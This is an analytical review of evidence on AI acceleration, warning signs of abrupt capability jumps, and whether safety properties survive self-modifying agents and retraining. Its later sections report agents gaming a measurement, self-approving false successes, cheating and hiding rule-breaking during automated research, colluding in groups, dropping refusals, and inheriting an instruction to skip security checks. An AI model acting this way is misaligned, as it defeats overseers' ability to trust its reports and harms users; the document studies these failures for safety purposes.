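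The best candidate for a real jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had in early 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this slightly above the trend but well within the margin of error, so the horizon data gave little sign of a coming jump. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, then estimated a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview.

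If the estimate is right, the horizon grew about sevenfold between two models, which should take more than eight months at the 89-day doubling time METR had calculated in January. That growth would almost use up a safety margin of 8, if time horizon were the right scale for the margin. But METR itself would say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks don't give reliable results beyond that length. A rise from 12 hours to 16 would be unremarkable, so the measurement can't show whether there was a jump.

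### METR's study of Anthropic

A large gain could be a single step, after which progress returns to its old pace, or the start of a faster pace. For a November study of Anthropic, METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

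The benchmark estimate behind this, 1.9 times, comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. But METR also had scores for three unreleased internal models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Including these makes a lasting increase in pace look more likely than a single jump. A lasting increase is worse for overseers in one respect, because it halves the time they have after every future warning.

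The estimate depends heavily on how the data are analyzed. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

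All of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026). An employee may now try many more ideas because an experiment that took two days to set up takes an afternoon, but somebody still has to decide which are worth trying.

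METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Dean Ball objects in Hyperdimensional that the computing used to run finished models matters too. Anthropic's agents rely on it to write code, design experiments and produce synthetic data, and every frontier laboratory has expanded it enormously. If he is right, part of what looks like self-improvement comes from greater spending on computing, and would slow down if that spending did. Hiring may also matter, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor.

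In informal polls, employees gave a much higher figure, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to be wary of such surveys. A person who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run.

METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are still unsure how to put it together. Ball reports that sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, complained of a lack of empirical rigour, partly because of the redactions, or attributed the growth to spending on computing. The redactions may also hide stronger evidence for acceleration, as Mowshowitz suspects.

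Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speedup from AI have differed. Its public risk report of August described the speedup as large but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

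In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by the company's own models. This measures who does the work, while METR tried to measure how fast the models improve, and the two can differ. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went no faster, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration implies a speedup nearer 1.7 times. Most of the gain would then have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead, which is also what the staff told METR.

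The share of the company's research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and another rise of that size would matter more for oversight than the doubled pace. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from these figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027. That projection is risky because it relies on six months of self-rated data, and because the last parts of the work to hand over may be the hardest.

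Few people predicted the doubling. Mowshowitz says that METR's own team, which specializes in measuring AI progress, hadn't expected substantial acceleration. They missed a change in slope, which should be easier to foresee than a jump.

### How often other technologies have jumped

Technologies outside AI have longer records. In *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for sudden leaps and measured each by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equalled. The group found ten leaps that clearly equalled more than a century of progress on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

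Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Before 1945, the best explosives released perhaps twice as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and the first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken thousands of years. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were expensive.

The atomic bomb shows that a jump can surprise people who follow trends but not those who understand the mechanism. Nobody could have predicted it from a graph of explosives up to 1940, but several physicists saw the possibility once they knew that uranium nuclei could split. The jump in ship size with the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, was even easier to foresee because its designers chose its size. A laboratory training a new model can choose how much computing to use but not what the model will be able to do.

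These ten events don't give a simple base rate. AI Impacts looked for dramatic cases, so its collection isn't a random sample. A bigger problem is that much smaller jumps could also exceed a safety margin. If capability doubles every four months, an eightfold margin corresponds to one year of progress, so a jump worth 13 months would exceed it. A survey of jumps worth ten years or a hundred is little help in estimating how often one-year jumps occur, and those are presumably much more common.

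### Warning signs before a tipping point

A system may behave differently as a jump approaches, even if nobody can predict the jump from a trend. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied one such change, called critical slowing down.

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small push, quickly if the sides are steep and slowly if they are shallow. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return, until at some point it doesn't return and settles somewhere else. An observer who can't see the bowl can still notice that the ball is taking longer to return.

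Let k be the rate of recovery per day, so that a push of size 1 shrinks to e^(−kt) after t days. If small random pushes arrive all the time, then:

correlation between one day and the next = e^(−k)

variance = (strength of the pushes)/(2k)

As k falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation rises from about 0.37 to about 0.90 and the variance increases tenfold. Both quantities rise before any dramatic change, and an observer can calculate them from ordinary records. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues set out the general case in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009).

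The method has worked in at least one real ecosystem. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a lake full of smaller fish and compared it with a nearby lake they left alone. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

Slower recovery from small disturbances warns of an abrupt change only if the system loses stability gradually. A single large disturbance can tip a system whose stability has not declined, and then there is nothing to detect beforehand. Ditlevsen and Johnsen argued in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010) that this happened in the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. They found no sign of slowing recovery before those events in the ice-core record.

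A rapid change in conditions can also cause tipping without warning, as Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues explain in *Tipping points in open systems* (2012). Suppose the bowl keeps its shape but slides sideways at speed v. The ball follows, at a distance of v/k behind the lowest point. If the rim is a distance d away, the ball stays in only while

v < k × d

With k = 1 a day and d = 3 metres, the ball can follow a bowl that moves 2 metres a day but not one that moves 4. The recovery rate is the same in both cases, so watching for slower recovery would not reveal the danger. Similarly, in Li and Lu's model of oversight, overseers can keep up with some rises in requirements if they happen over five years, but not if they happen overnight.

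For AI, the equivalent of a push might be a misleading instruction, and the recovery time might be the number of steps an agent takes to return to its proper task. Developers could measure this in each version with little effort. Comparing the results might reveal a slow loss of stability, such as drift made up of changes that are each small enough to pass a gate. But it probably wouldn't help with a training run that changes a system greatly in one night.

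### Sudden changes inside neural networks

Neural networks also change abruptly during training. The clearest example is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. In one case the network got almost all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but did no better than guessing on new ones. It took nearly a million steps to do as well on new examples, and most of that improvement came late and quickly.

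Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what was going on inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles, as if turning the clock's hand twice. To add a and b, it favoured the answer c that made this largest:

cos(2πn(a + b − c)/113)

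Here n is a whole number that sets how far the hand turns for each hour. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network used several values of n at once, which made the correct answer stand out from its neighbours.

Once they knew this, they could measure how well the network would do if it used only the rotation method. That score improved steadily for thousands of rounds of training while performance on new examples was still poor. The network had first memorised its examples, then built the general method alongside the memorised answers. Its performance on new examples jumped only in the last stage, when it discarded those answers.

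This is good evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual and measurable cause. The limit was monitoring-based by the perfect-observation test, because someone who measured the right quantity would have had plenty of warning. But Nanda and colleagues found that quantity by reverse-engineering a network that had already learned the method, so they could not have used it to watch for an ability that nobody had yet seen.

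Other signs can be used without knowing what method the network will find. In the preprint *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues found that certain oscillations in the training error during the first few rounds indicated whether a network would later grok. Learning what the oscillations mean still requires a collection of similar networks that did or didn't grok.

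Abrupt changes also occur outside toy problems. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found that, during a short period early in training, language models develop a simple mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. At the same time, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and a bump appears in the training error curve.

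Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, can shift behaviour just as sharply. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice, and the models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In the simplest version, they changed only a tiny part of the model and tracked the direction of that change during training. The direction turned abruptly within a small number of steps, and the harmful behaviour appeared around the same time.

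Training makes its largest updates to a model's weights when the model is changing fastest, so a peak in update size is a natural warning of abrupt change. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Arnold and Lörch found that the main change in behaviour came after this peak. A developer could therefore pause training at the peak and test the model before its behaviour has fully shifted. However, Arnold and Lörch were studying a known kind of misbehaviour and knew which questions to ask the model, whereas a developer couldn't tell from the peak alone what was about to change.

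### When the system changes its own design

All of these warning signs depend on comparing a system with its own past or with similar systems, and a redesign can make that comparison meaningless. For example, the rotation measure is useless for a network that adds by another method, and a recovery time measured on one agent may not apply to a successor with different memory and tools.

Those who expect gradual change can answer that engineers have redesigned AI systems many times without breaking the broad trends. The slope of Epoch's index changed when reasoning models arrived, but the index didn't jump, and most new versions have performed about as well as the trend in earlier ones suggested. Progress that comes from many separate improvements tends to be regular, whoever makes them. This is a fair reason to expect the next version to be near the trend, but a weaker one for versions designed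 mainly by AI, because METR found that people at Anthropic still made the most important contributions to training.

Testing a new version before using it is better at finding abilities than at ruling them out. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of a model that doesn't lie in any of a hundred tests but might still lie in other situations. Evaluators also don't have a complete list of abilities to test for, and an ability that first appears in a redesigned system is especially likely to be missing from the list.

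Laboratories could collect more direct evidence on whether jumps are foreseeable. The internal data that Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a future model's results. If laboratories recorded such forecasts before each training run and published the errors afterwards, outsiders could see how often a new version exceeded its forecast by more than the safety margin, and whether the errors grew as AI systems did more of the design. A clean record would take a long time to become reassuring, because even after 20 versions in a row without exceeding the margin, the chance that the next one would exceed it could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

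## Whether safety properties survive self-modification

Developers could accurately forecast how capable the next version will be without knowing whether it will still refuse harmful requests, follow its instructions and check its own work. They can test for these properties before a change, but the results apply to the new version only if it keeps those properties. Several studies have measured whether the properties carry over in systems that modified themselves, mostly over a few rounds and often with small models.

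### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the coding agent that uses tests in place of Schmidhuber's proofs. It started as one simple agent built on a language model whose weights never changed. The agent could edit its own Python code, including its tools and workflow, but not the outer procedure that chose which version to modify next. In each of 80 rounds, one version read the logs of its own test results, chose a feature to add and wrote it into a copy of itself.

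The best version solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first. Coding skill can survive a change as large as replacing the underlying model. When Zhang and colleagues switched both agents to a newer model, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

The experiment provides much less evidence about safety. The procedure kept any new version that ran and could still edit code, so it would have kept one that had become careless or dishonest. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments and found no harmful behaviour, but they did not report a safety score for each version. A separate run was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. In that run, one version got a perfect score by defeating the measurement instead of fixing the problem.

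The procedure also kept an archive of old versions, so a bad change did not affect every later version. The best agent's lineage included two versions that scored lower than their parents. A gate that rejected every drop in score would have blocked that lineage.

### What agents learn from experience

An agent can become less safe even if nobody changes its weights or code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused only 54.4%, and it produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

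In another test, a program spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise a team of coding agents. In the winning arrangement, three agents each wrote a solution and a final step combined the results. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the arrangement looked harmless. The final step tended to select the most detailed solution, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

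Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Because the tests were ten rounds apart, the drop could have taken anywhere from one round to ten. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

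In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied how a trained habit wears off. They trained small models to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave them up to five rounds of easy problems and tested them on hard ones. The models' weights stayed fixed during these rounds, but each model could see its earlier choices and rewards.

The models lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for answering directly. They gained 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On an easy problem, the tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/1.2, or about 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, the threshold was 10 percentage points. The models were right to stop using the tool on easy problems, but they also stopped using it on hard ones.

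The table combines these results. DPO trains a model towards preferred behaviour using pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO does so using rewards.

| System | What changed | Rounds | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Saved strategies | 3 | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Coding team on Qwen2.5-72B | Organisation of the work | 20 | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
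| Qwen3-4B with DPO | Record of past rewards | 5 | Tool used on hard problems | 59.2% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | Record of past rewards | 5 | Tool used on hard problems | 57.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Record of past rewards | 5 | Tool used on hard problems | 58.6% | 47.1% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of the habit as a tipping point, but their figures look more like an uneven decline. The largest drop came in the first round for the model trained with GRPO and in the second for the one trained with DPO. Tool use is also only a stand-in for a safety property.

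Their experiment with groups fits the idea of tipping better. Eight agents each decided whether to collude, after training that discouraged it. In one version, collusion succeeded if at least four agents joined. Success multiplied a colluder's capital by 1.2 and failure multiplied it by 0.8, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. An agent that expects collusion to succeed with probability s can expect to multiply its capital by:

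1.2s + 0.8(1 − s) = 0.8 + 0.4s

This is more than 1 only if s is above one half, so a small rise in s, from 45% to 55%, is enough to make colluding the better choice. In one run, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success needed six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often almost to zero. So experience can strengthen or weaken a trained rule, depending on whether it rewards following the rule or breaking it.

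### Mistakes that later versions inherit

The robot agent mentioned earlier, which approved its own failures, comes from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The agents could write control programs and save skills and notes for later tasks, but the language model's weights stayed fixed. One agent, practising without an outside judge, wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the program on 16 attempts. In the three that failed, the object had not moved at all, so the program had no example of an object that moved to the wrong place.

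Later, 91% of the successes the program reported were false. The agent stopped trying once the program reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The agent also recorded the program's result in its notes as a fact, and every later session received it. This was one of three runs, and it concerned success at a task, not safety. But a self-modifying system could lose a safety check in the same way, by relying on a test it had checked against too few kinds of failure.

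GPT-5.6 Sol, another agent in the study, did worse with its own library of saved experience than with an empty one. It completed 42.4% of the hardest set of simulated tasks with its own library, 46.9% with an empty one, and 60.6% with one that Claude Opus 5 had built. Sol's library was full of thresholds and offsets from earlier tasks, and Sol kept adjusting them after they had failed on new scenes.

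A bad instruction can also persist after the conditions that produced it are gone. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can revise both an agent and the procedure for improving it. The researchers planted tasks that were easier to complete if the agent didn't check the certificates that prove a website's identity. The system added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks.

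Tools can carry hidden faults in the same way. Shao and colleagues had agents write a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking a file archive, and then gave them a similar job that might be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive that could be malicious. Averaged over eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. An agent that wrote new code each time might have made many of the same mistakes, so this figure does not show how much of the risk came from reuse.

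### Ordinary retraining

Changes to the weights are harder to inspect than a line in a file of notes. Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause the same broad misbehaviour as the bad advice described earlier, an effect that Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. A developer who tested such a model only on programming would miss most of the change.

In that experiment, people deliberately chose the bad examples. Shao and colleagues found a milder effect in models that generated their own training examples and improved by setting themselves coding tasks and solving them. Every model they tested gave fewer safe answers afterwards, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. They also repeated the training for 200 steps on two small models, measuring safety every ten steps, and found a gradual decline with no sudden drop. A separate agent that trained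 itself to operate a computer lost its earlier habits of refusing harmful instructions and avoiding fraudulent websites.

If training can wear away good behaviour, developers might try to establish it more deeply at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested doing this through midtraining, a stage between a model's first training on general text and its later training in particular skills. OpenAI trained one small model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and a second on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, while a third skipped the stage. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

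The effect of the training hardly extended beyond questions similar to the documents. On multiple-choice questions of that kind, the models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on documents about good behaviour scoring highest. On more realistic chat tests, the two models trained on documents scored about equally on most measures, and neither scored below the model without this training. On tests in which the models acted as agents, average scores for the three did not differ significantly.

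This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to set a model's character early, but the effect of the bad examples faded too. Scores on all but one of the chat tests also rose during the later training in reasoning and coding. Retraining for capability therefore doesn't always reduce safety, and may sometimes improve it. OpenAI tried only one kind of document and one size of model, and acknowledges that the models may have behaved better because they recognised the tests.

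### Keeping or restoring safety

Some trained behaviour lasts. Han and colleagues also had groups of eight agents negotiate over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. Untrained models increasingly proposed changes against their role. A model trained with DPO kept such violations low throughout, although the same method had failed to preserve tool use in mathematics. Training may last longer when it covers the situation where the pressure arises, but two experiments are too few to establish this.

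Simple repairs recover part of the safety an agent has lost. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its saved strategies as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering about 28% of the loss. A safety reminder in the last step of the coding team's workflow recovered about 24%. Further safety training of one self-trained model raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. These were all light interventions, so the results don't show that a full repair is impossible.

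The best evidence for repair comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten problems in other models, including deception, flattery of users and power-seeking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each in about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results.

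The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before)/(perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test, 60% on another and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average is 50%. This gave the agents a reason to fix the behaviour in general instead of overfitting to one test. A separate check rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable.

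The agents reduced all ten problems. For each one, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise. In an early trial on a frontier model, another version of Claude retrained an unfinished copy of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. This brought the copy's scores on the same ten problems close to those of the released model.

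These results show that AI systems can repair known, measurable faults quickly, which would be valuable between rounds of self-modification. But most of the repaired models had between 2 and 7 billion weights, and the study did not test whether the repairs lasted through later rounds. Monitors also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid that they had broken a rule. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but others may have contained cheating that went undetected.

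They chose problems with good existing tests partly because mistakes are easier to catch there. In the rest of alignment research, success is hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents doing this research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. A laboratory might then retrain a successor with a faulty method and be confident that the successor was safe.

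### Gradual and sudden losses

Suppose that after every round, a laboratory reruns the same standard tests, which cover the system's ordinary tasks and its response to harmful requests. The table sorts the losses by how fast they happened and whether these tests would probably have caught them.

| Loss | Pace | Would ordinary tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer safe answers after self-training | Gradual | Yes, by comparison with the first version |
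| Less tool use in mathematics | Gradual but uneven | Yes, if they include hard problems |
| Fewer refusals after saving strategies or reorganising work | Unknown, since researchers tested only before and after | Yes |
| Refund habit | Sudden, within ten rounds | Yes, but only after it has formed |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning | Abrupt in at least one study | Yes, if they go beyond the subject of the training |
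| Faulty robot checker | Sudden, in the first session | Not if the agent runs them |
| Inherited instruction to skip a security check | Sudden, then lasting | Probably not |
| Hidden fault in a reused tool | Present from the start | Often not, until a harmful input triggers it |

A safety check that compares each version only with the previous one can miss gradual losses. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 90% of test requests and loses half a percentage point in each of 20 rounds. If each test uses 400 new requests, the random error in comparing two successive versions is about two points, so a half-point loss is too small to detect reliably. After 20 rounds, the model has lost ten points, which is about four times the random error in comparing the first and last versions. The laboratory should keep the original version's results and compare every candidate with them as well.

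When a safety property is lost suddenly, the timing and size of the test matter more. If the laboratory tests every tenth round, a harmful habit can affect customers for up to nine rounds before anyone looks. Testing each new memory before the agent can use it would remove that delay, but the test has to be large enough. If a habit shows up in one request in ten, a test of ten requests has a 35% chance of missing it.

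Test results also depend on who chooses the test. In the robot study, some agents practised on real hardware and stopped early if they succeeded ten times in a row. Six practice runs ended this way, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded in all ten scenes that a person set up, and two succeeded in only four. The agents had arranged their own practice scenes and seldom created hard ones. In one task, 10 of an agent's 64 practice scenes required it to turn an object by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 scenes a person had prepared.

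Agents that check their own work have a similar weakness. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents checked their solutions more than 99% of the time and that about 93% of the errors these checks reported were real, but many errors went undetected. A reported error is therefore worth taking seriously, but a check that finds no error is much weaker evidence that the solution is correct. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes letting agents keep improving their own tests but requiring each version to pass a sealed outside test before use.

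Comparing checkers with an outside evaluation can also reveal faults to repair, though this was never done for the faulty robot checker. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared automatic checkers with a separate reference evaluation on 450 simple tasks and found 76 cases in which the checker was at fault. Up to three rounds of repair fixed 68 of them, and the checkers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

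The faulty checker, the refund habit and the inherited instruction are all monitoring-based problems under the perfect-observation test. Each existed as readable text or code, so someone who noticed it and understood what it did could have removed it. Retraining is a harder case, because developers mostly have to test the new model to learn how it behaves.

These studies are also biased towards safety losses that tests can find, because researchers can report only what they detect. They are good evidence that safety can decline during self-modification, but they can't show how often it declines in ways that every available test would miss.

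### What the experiments leave out

Most of the runs were short. If each round has a 1% chance of causing a sudden loss of a safety property, the chance that no loss occurs is 97% over three rounds and 37% over 100. Laboratories may eventually run thousands of rounds, so a risk too small to appear in these experiments could still matter.

Few studies measure safety in frontier models that modify themselves. The robot study used several of the strongest models of 2026, but it measured task success, not safety. Shao and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 records of past experience. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose whatever had earned high ratings before, even when it harmed the user or the company. However, the researchers wrote those records by hand, so the test shows how models respond to misleading experience but doesn't measure how often they would accumulate it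 themselves.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns systems that change how they improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed outer procedure, and most of the other systems also learned by methods that people had set. Luo and colleagues report that none of the physical robot studies they reviewed separated gains due to recursion from gains due to a fixed method that kept producing better robots. The Hyperagents experiment, a rare exception, examined security and found that the fault persisted.

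According to Pu and colleagues, studies of systems that revise and reuse their improvement procedure have focused on capability. Few also check whether the same versions still obey their constraints and whether people can still intervene effectively. Separate studies can't fill this gap, because finding that one system improves and another stays safe doesn't show that a single system can do both. The survey also cites an earlier review that found little evidence that repairs last across successors.

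Pu and colleagues recommend an experiment to isolate the effect of a new improvement procedure. When a system proposes to change its procedure, researchers would copy it and run one copy with the old procedure and the other with the new one, on the same budget. They would compare the two with an outside test after each round. If the copy with the new procedure became more capable but lost its refusals sooner, the researchers would know that the new procedure was responsible, and they could go back to the other copy.
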